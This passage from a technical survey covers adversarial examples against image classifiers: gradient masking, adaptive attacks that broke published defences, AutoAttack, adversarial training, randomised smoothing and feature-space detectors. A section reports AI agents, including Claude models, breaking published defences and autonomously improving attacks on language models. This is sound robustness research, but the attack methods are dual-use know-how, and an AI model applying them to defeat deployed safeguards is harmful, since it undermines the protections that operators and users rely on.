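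Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of the steps, so 50 steps with a slope of 0.5 each give a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁵, and 50 steps with a slope of 1.5 give one of more than 600 million, neither of which is useful to an attacker. Some defences create such chains by running a network repeatedly to clean up an image before classifying it. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the chain in the backward pass, or can search only among images that the clean-up does not change. For the second approach, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that already look clean, and adjusts z instead of the pixels.

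### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven defences, including one detector, masked their gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the designers had chosen. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and no attack reduced their robustness below the reported figures.

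| Defence | Data | Reported accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image, for example from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up the image | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

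Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, and they built a special attack that could handle the encoded values. Their own results suggested that this attack was too weak, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the special attack, but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

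The final 30% is also well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. If the encoding weakens the attack used in training, the network trains on weak examples and stays vulnerable to stronger attacks.

The resizing defence's designers tested it by attacking a small, fixed set of random patterns. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero just by averaging over random draws, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

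Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative network. They searched the generator's outputs and found adversarial examples that a perfect replacement step would have left unchanged, but the actual step altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. Part of the protection therefore came from inaccuracies in the defence, which are a poor basis for security.

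Athalye and colleagues think masking is worth nothing if it merely makes attacks slower. They regard two defences as equally robust if attacks succeed equally often against both, even if an attack takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other. They accept that a designer may keep some things secret, and the designers of the patch-based defence told them that it might hold up better against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it chose its patches.

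### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Almost no defence came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They circumvented all thirteen with existing techniques. They offered the designers their code or adversarial examples beforehand. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

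Some of the original tests had simply stopped too early. One defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small L∞ budget of 0.01, after attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack bit by bit:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
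| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that last attack | 0% |

Another defence, k-winners-take-all, masked its gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the class scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the scores nearby. The designers relied mainly on transfer attacks to show that the defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked it using the gradient averaged over 20,000 random points around the image. This reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

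Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's predictions. Its designers had attacked it by creating several adversarial examples and averaging their perturbations, which doesn't help much if each individual attack has failed. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient step of the attack, and accuracy dropped from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network without the defence has an accuracy of 42.5%, so nearly all the apparent gain came from the weak test.

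The most instructive failure was a classifier made up of ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right, and at first expected it to be robust. But the original attack tried to maximise the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do that by raising all ten scores equally, which uses up the perturbation budget without changing the answer. Tramèr and colleagues' attack instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

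Tramèr and colleagues avoid calling these ideas worthless. ME-Net, for instance, deletes random pixels and fills them in again. An attack that averaged over this randomness cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%. But when they attacked the underlying classifier alone, they couldn't get it below 10%, which is surprising for a network trained without adversarial examples. As with thermometer encoding, though, adding the defence to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack, from more than 40% to 32%.

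### AutoAttack

If even careful designers get their tests wrong, a standard test with nothing to adjust would help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best image so far.
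- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again trying nine classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The different loss deals with a simple kind of masking. Suppose the logits are 3 for the right class and 1 and 0 for two others. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves the answer unchanged, but the probability of the right class is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The slope of the usual cross-entropy loss is then zero. Croce and Hein divide by the spread of the logits instead:

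DLR = − ( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The result is −2/3 for both the logits 3, 1 and 0 and the logits 300, 100 and 0.

On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The variety of attacks mattered a great deal, as APGD-CE left one CIFAR-10 network with 89.48% accuracy, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero.

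Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, not the ultimate attack, and the k-winners-take-all defence shows why. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 18.5%, below the reported 52.4%, but the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced such a network to 0.16% at almost the same budget. FAB fooled the network on no additional images, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than either version of APGD. These results suggest gradient masking, but a fixed suite can't adapt to it by averaging over thousands of nearby points, as Tramèr and colleagues did. A designer who tries many variants and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may also select for weaknesses that the suite misses.

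*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked combination of attacks with one found by automatic search. The search still draws on existing attacks, though, and doesn't examine how a new defence works.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. DiffPure, published in 2022, uses one to clean an image before classifying it. It adds enough random noise to drown out an adversarial change, then runs the model to remove the noise. The classifier needs no retraining, which makes DiffPure an attractive alternative to adversarial training.

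It is also very hard to test. The noise makes the gradient random, and computing the full gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes more memory than is practical. The original DiffPure evaluation therefore ran AutoAttack with an indirect estimate of the gradient. It reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which adds that later experiments found the gains from diffusion models to be overestimated.

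Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks were suitable for testing purification, and proposed new evaluation guidelines. *ADBM* (2024) describes a test that needs more computation. It stores only part of the forward computation and recalculates the rest when needed, which makes the full gradient practical to compute. It also uses many PGD steps and averages over many random draws. Under this test, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41% and 46%, depending on the denoising method and the number of steps. The drop of 25 to 30 points from the original result is approximate, because the test settings may differ.

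Even so, DiffPure provided some protection, whereas an undefended network would have almost none. Lee and Kim went on to propose an improved purifier, and so did *ADBM*.

### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a different kind of defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). As *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains, the defence shrinks the image to several sizes, adds noise to each copy, enlarges the copies to full size, adds noise again and feeds the whole stack to the network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce scores. A formula called CrossMax combines these scores and is meant to be more robust than averaging them. The implementation also randomly changes contrast and colour.

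The idea is reasonable, since an attacker has to find one change that works at every resolution and fools most of the layers. But the noise makes the gradient random, so the defence may look stronger than it is if the attack doesn't average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

### AI agents as attackers

In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. Each round takes skilled people time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work.

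AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent can break published defences against adversarial examples. It began with 612,495 research papers, which were narrowed down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of these didn't work even after several hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark adds 24 more from a self-study course, which presents the same kinds of defences in short, tidy code. For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images to alter, and a limit on how much it may change each one. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

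That rule means an agent can't be expected to reach 100%. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, would count as unbroken even after a thorough attack, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04%, just over half its clean accuracy of 87.14%.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in their final paper that the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of the real ones. The figures in the first preprint were lower because it covered only individual agents and older models. In that version, the best results were 75% on the exercises, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 21% on the real defences, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4, which the team added later, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences by itself.

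The preprint also shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Getting the defence to run on an image and return class probabilities | 31 |
| Obtaining a usable gradient | 22 |
| Making FGSM work | 13 |
| Making PGD work well enough to break the defence | 11 |

The agent failed on twenty defences before it could attack them, in large part because of old software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Even giving a model the published paper that explained how to break the defence made little difference.

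These results stop at models from 2025. *Claudini* (2026) provides later evidence from a neighbouring field, attacks on language models. Agents received a library of existing attacks with their past results and a script for scoring new ones, then proposed, wrote and tested improvements without human help. Their attacks clearly outperformed more than 30 existing methods and also worked on a larger model not used during development. Image defences pose different problems, particularly when the code is old. Still, the result weakens Tramèr and colleagues' case against automating adaptive attacks. Their point that no single strategy works against every defence is a good objection to a fixed suite of attacks, but a weaker one to an agent that can read the code and try something new.

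### Signs that a test is too weak

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, as happened with thermometer encoding.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed.
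- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

One defence in the 2020 study shows why such checks are useful. It combined many small classifiers through an error-correcting code, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier should do better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The reported accuracy was too high because the defence used a sequence of exponentials and logarithms that cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these unnecessary steps and refined the attack, which reduced accuracy at the standard budget from 57% to under 5%.

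They also became suspicious when an adaptive attack did no better than one that ignored the defence, when the attack had only about ten steps, and when a defence without adversarial training outperformed one that used it. A long list of attacks didn't reassure them if most were close variants of PGD, since these tend to fail together. More convincing evidence came from the classifier made of ten detectors. After they corrected its test, doubling the number of steps and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

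Researchers have since begun to treat the five signs as a pass-or-fail test, which Athalye and colleagues had not intended. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because its gradients are masked.

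## Adversarial training from 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it is still learning and teaching it the right answers to the attacked images. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences in 2018, and only two, both forms of adversarial training, kept the robustness their designers had reported. Adversarial training is still the main defence, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that every competitive model on RobustBench relies on it.

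### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is an attack on one image, and the outer minimum is training. If the minimized loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network on the training images. But PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a low training loss suggests robustness but does not prove it.

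A typical run on CIFAR-10 repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Attack it with 7 to 10 PGD steps of 2/255 each.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and change the weights to reduce it.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network.

Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 14/255, almost the full width of the allowed range. Training needs new examples after each update because the update changes which alterations fool the model.

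Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst alteration. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Training neural networks this way meets neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

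In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. Their robust MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

Network size strongly affected whether adversarial training worked. A small network that could learn MNIST from ordinary images gave the same answer for every digit when trained against PGD. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to put the whole box of allowed alterations around each training image on the correct side, not just the image itself.

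### What raised robust accuracy

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists dozens of later CIFAR-10 models, all tested at 8/255. The table shows some of the main advances, with the 2017 network's AutoAttack result for comparison.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
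| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images in place of extra photographs | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data, and more computing power | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits robust error into two parts. Some images are misclassified even without an attack, while others are classified correctly but lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across. For the last model in the table, the two parts are 6.32% and 19.97% of test images. The loss has a term for each:

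L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) over all x′ within the budget

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in these probabilities under attack, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. This second term doesn't use the correct label. The constant β sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy.

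Suppose two networks classify the same picture of a dog, with "cat" as the only alternative:

| Network | Probability of "dog", clean | Probability of "dog", attacked | First term | KL divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.357 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The confident but less stable network A has the lower loss when β = 1, but network B has the lower loss when β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used.

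Robust accuracy rose with network size across three networks from one 2021 paper, all trained with 100 million synthetic images. It was 58.50% for the small network, 63.38% for the medium one and 66.10% for the large one, while clean accuracy rose by less than 1.5 points.

More data helps partly because adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting: after a certain point, robust accuracy on new images gets worse even though training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Huang and colleagues consider synthetic images arguably the most effective remedy so far. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues published a method that trains a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and uses it to generate millions of new images. This gives the classifier far more variety than the original 50,000 images, without any new photographs.

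During adversarial training, Huang and colleagues' own method also trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features for the same image. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. A simple classifier built on the diffusion features alone withstood small changes to images better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

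### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why CIFAR-10, a simple dataset by modern standards, was still unsolved. They trained WideResNets, the usual type of network for this problem, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains no matter how large they get. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

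With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computing power was to increase the number of parameters and the amount of training data at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, had too many parameters and too little data. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same computing power beat it by 71.59% to 70.69%. The study's largest model set the record of 73.71%. Another model, trained without real photographs, reached 71.7%.

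The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The record model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extrapolates very far from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

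A small experiment suggested another reason for a limit, because people also misclassified some images altered by an attack. AutoAttack had fooled the record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

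Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the altered images no longer showed the class on their label. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. A network that labels an altered photograph of a horse as a cat may therefore be right, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error. The rest of the 727 images showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

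The two estimates of 90% may agree partly by luck. Only three people took part, all from the team, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. Still, if a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another, no classifier can be both correct and fully robust at that budget. Such changes don't explain most of the remaining errors, since people could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images.

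### The best results by late 2026

The CIFAR-10 record appears to have stood since 2024. In May 2026, Croce and colleagues still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, at 73.71%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already trained robust network. It also reports 62.12% for a MeanSparse model on ImageNet. RobustBench now lists the two models at 73.10% and 58.92%, slightly below the networks they were built from. RobustBench publishes each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack, so a stronger attack probably explains the difference. If so, the apparent gains came from making attacks harder to run, as with many of the defences from 2018 and 2020.

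Progress has been faster on ImageNet. Its standard budget is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10, because larger images give an attacker more values to change. The best RobustBench entry from 2019 had 29.22% robust accuracy. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61% using a transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that minor design changes made a large difference. The most important was replacing the layer that divides the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. By May 2026, the top entry on RobustBench had 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy.

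The best published result is well above that and isn't in the RobustBench tables. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a giant transformer on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion images from the web. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous record under AutoAttack. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on images only 84 pixels wide, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel images. The model still misclassifies 29% of the test images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to four levels.

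### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lost on average.

| Test | Compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same type | Compared with the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models, compared with the best ordinary model |
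|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The first column comes closest to showing how much adversarial training itself lowers ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in other ways, and some were trained on enormous private image collections. But Bunzel could find exact matches for only 90 of the models, and took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model libraries instead of training new networks. Many of the robust models also used extra or synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts didn't have, so the drop could be larger if both had the same data.

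*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) used both ordinary and adversarial training on three sizes of the same ImageNet transformer. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. RobustBench lists clean accuracies of 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76% for the adversarially trained versions, about 8 to 9 points lower.

On ImageNet, losing 8.5 points of accuracy means 85 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary photographs, which is a serious drawback for a user who never faces an attack.

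### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of clean accuracy can be inherent in the data. In a simplified version of their example, a classifier has to tell dogs from cats using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature, such as overall shape, indicates the right animal 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. The weak features, such as details of texture, each average +0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1.

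A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 is about +0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can lower each weak feature by 0.06 moves a dog's average to about −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features and accept 95% accuracy. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the features themselves.

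The argument is sound for data like these. Whether photographs resemble them is another matter, and several results suggest that a shortage of data and capacity explains much of the loss:

- A 2020 paper trained the same large CIFAR-10 network with and without extra photographs. According to Croce and colleagues, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.
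- Wang and colleagues' giant ImageNet model has higher clean accuracy than many ordinary networks, including the three ordinary transformers above.
- *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with a tiny budget of 0.5/255 improved the clean accuracy of transformers, though it lowered that of convolutional networks.

Combining models can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robust training. MixedNUTS, from 2024, blends the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network.

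None of this contradicts Tsipras and colleagues, since both accuracies can rise together until they reach any limit the data impose. A third explanation is that the training objective is partly responsible. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The usual objective requires the network to give every altered image within the budget the same label as the original, even if people would label it differently. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks create such images during training as well as testing, which would mean the network learns from some wrong labels.

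The gains from more data and larger models suggest that much of today's gap could be closed. But nobody has yet closed it at the standard perturbation budgets, and it remains large on CIFAR-100, which has many classes and few examples of each.

### Attacks the training did not cover

Adversarial training protects a network against the changes included in the inner maximum, but other changes may still fool it. The simplest is a larger version of the same attack. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when attacks went slightly over that budget.

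Limiting the attack by a different distance can also lower robust accuracy. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 of its 255 levels, about 16 times what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model has 70.4% robust accuracy under an L2 budget, nearly as high as for L∞, but only 46.7% under a limit on L1, the sum of all the changes. The budgets are not equivalent, so the gap is only a rough guide, but robust accuracy under one distance clearly can't represent robustness under all three.

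Patches differ even more from the training conditions. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can turn black pixels white, a change almost 32 times the L∞ budget. A developer can train a classifier or an object detector against patches instead, but must decide in advance how large the patches may be and where they may appear.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under some natural changes to an image. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. A robust model chosen for a roadside camera could therefore do worse than an ordinary one in fog. Fog was an unfavourable case, though, and adversarial training does help on average across the blurs, noise and weather effects in that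 test set.

A network can also learn to resist only the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they replaced PGD with the one-step FGSM at a large budget. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes and produces a narrow range of patterns, so the network can learn to recognise those patterns instead of the object. The resulting networks did badly on normal images and had no robustness against PGD. Later researchers made one-step training work by adding a random start and other refinements. One such network from 2020 has 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to that of the original PGD-trained network, and training it took much less computation.

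### Robust models and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four robust ImageNet models sort images into categories much as people do. One reason to expect this is that robust networks ignore many changes that people can't see.

They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the models confidently classified differently. For example, one model had to classify a picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. The search adjusted the generator's input rather than the pixels, so the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, and each picture received ten judgements.

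The four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, no model did significantly better than chance.

The average of 50% follows from the design, because whenever two models disagree between two classes, exactly one of them matches the person. The main finding is that all four models predicted real people's judgments equally poorly. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged images as one of the models did, that model matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

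A second test avoided this complication by using seventeen other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often than the rest.

These pictures lie far outside the budget of 4/255 around any training photograph, so the results don't show that adversarial training failed at what it was designed to do. The training constrains the network's answers in a small region around each photograph, but not its decision boundaries elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues tested only models trained for this L∞ budget, and other kinds of robust training might give different results.

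### Certificates from random noise

A better attack may still succeed against an adversarially trained network. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed into a practical method in 2019, trains a network so that its answers come with a certificate of robustness. The developer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the training images and trains the network to classify them. To classify a new image, the software makes many noisy copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer.

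Let p be the probability that the network gives this answer for a random noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to the image with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof depends on how much the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the network's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.2 can lower p from 0.90 to no less than 0.81, and a shift of 0.4 can lower it to no less than 0.68. The shift must be at least 0.64 for p to reach 0.50, where another class might overtake it. The argument holds for any network and any attack.

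The software can't compute p exactly, so it uses a cautious estimate based on a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a large radius requires many runs of the network. A larger σ also extends the radius for a given p, but the noise hides more of the image, which makes it harder to keep p high. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each colour value by about half its full range.

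The guarantee applies only to L2 distance. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, well beyond a radius of 0.64. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that radius allows each value to change by only about three levels. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows less than half a level. The guarantee doesn't cover patches either, since turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, about 1.73. Rotations, fog and other changes that affect the whole image usually exceed the radius too.

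Huang and colleagues point out that certified defences often take much longer to run than adversarially trained networks, or do worse against actual attacks. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network labels 90% of the noisy copies of a dog as "cat", the wrong answer gets a certified radius of 0.64.

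## Outlier detectors that measure distance in feature space

Many of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 measured properties of the pixels, which are a poor guide to what a picture shows. Shifting a photograph of a dog sideways by one pixel changes thousands of values, but the picture still shows the same dog. An attack may change each value by only a few levels and still cause the classifier to label the photograph "cat". The classifier's features, the numbers computed by its hidden layers, should stay nearly the same for the shifted photograph and change a lot for the attacked one.

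Feinman and colleagues' density score already used features, and it failed on CIFAR-10. Later detectors also used features but measured distance differently, added earlier layers, or tested how the features respond to noise. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, describe the design these detectors share. A scoring function at each chosen layer rates how normal the features look, a combiner merges the ratings, and the detector rejects the image if the result crosses a threshold.

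### The Mahalanobis detector

The main example comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. It treats the features of each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Each cloud has its own centre, but all the clouds have the same shape:

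μ_c = average of f(x) over the training images of class c

Σ = average of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, each with its own class mean

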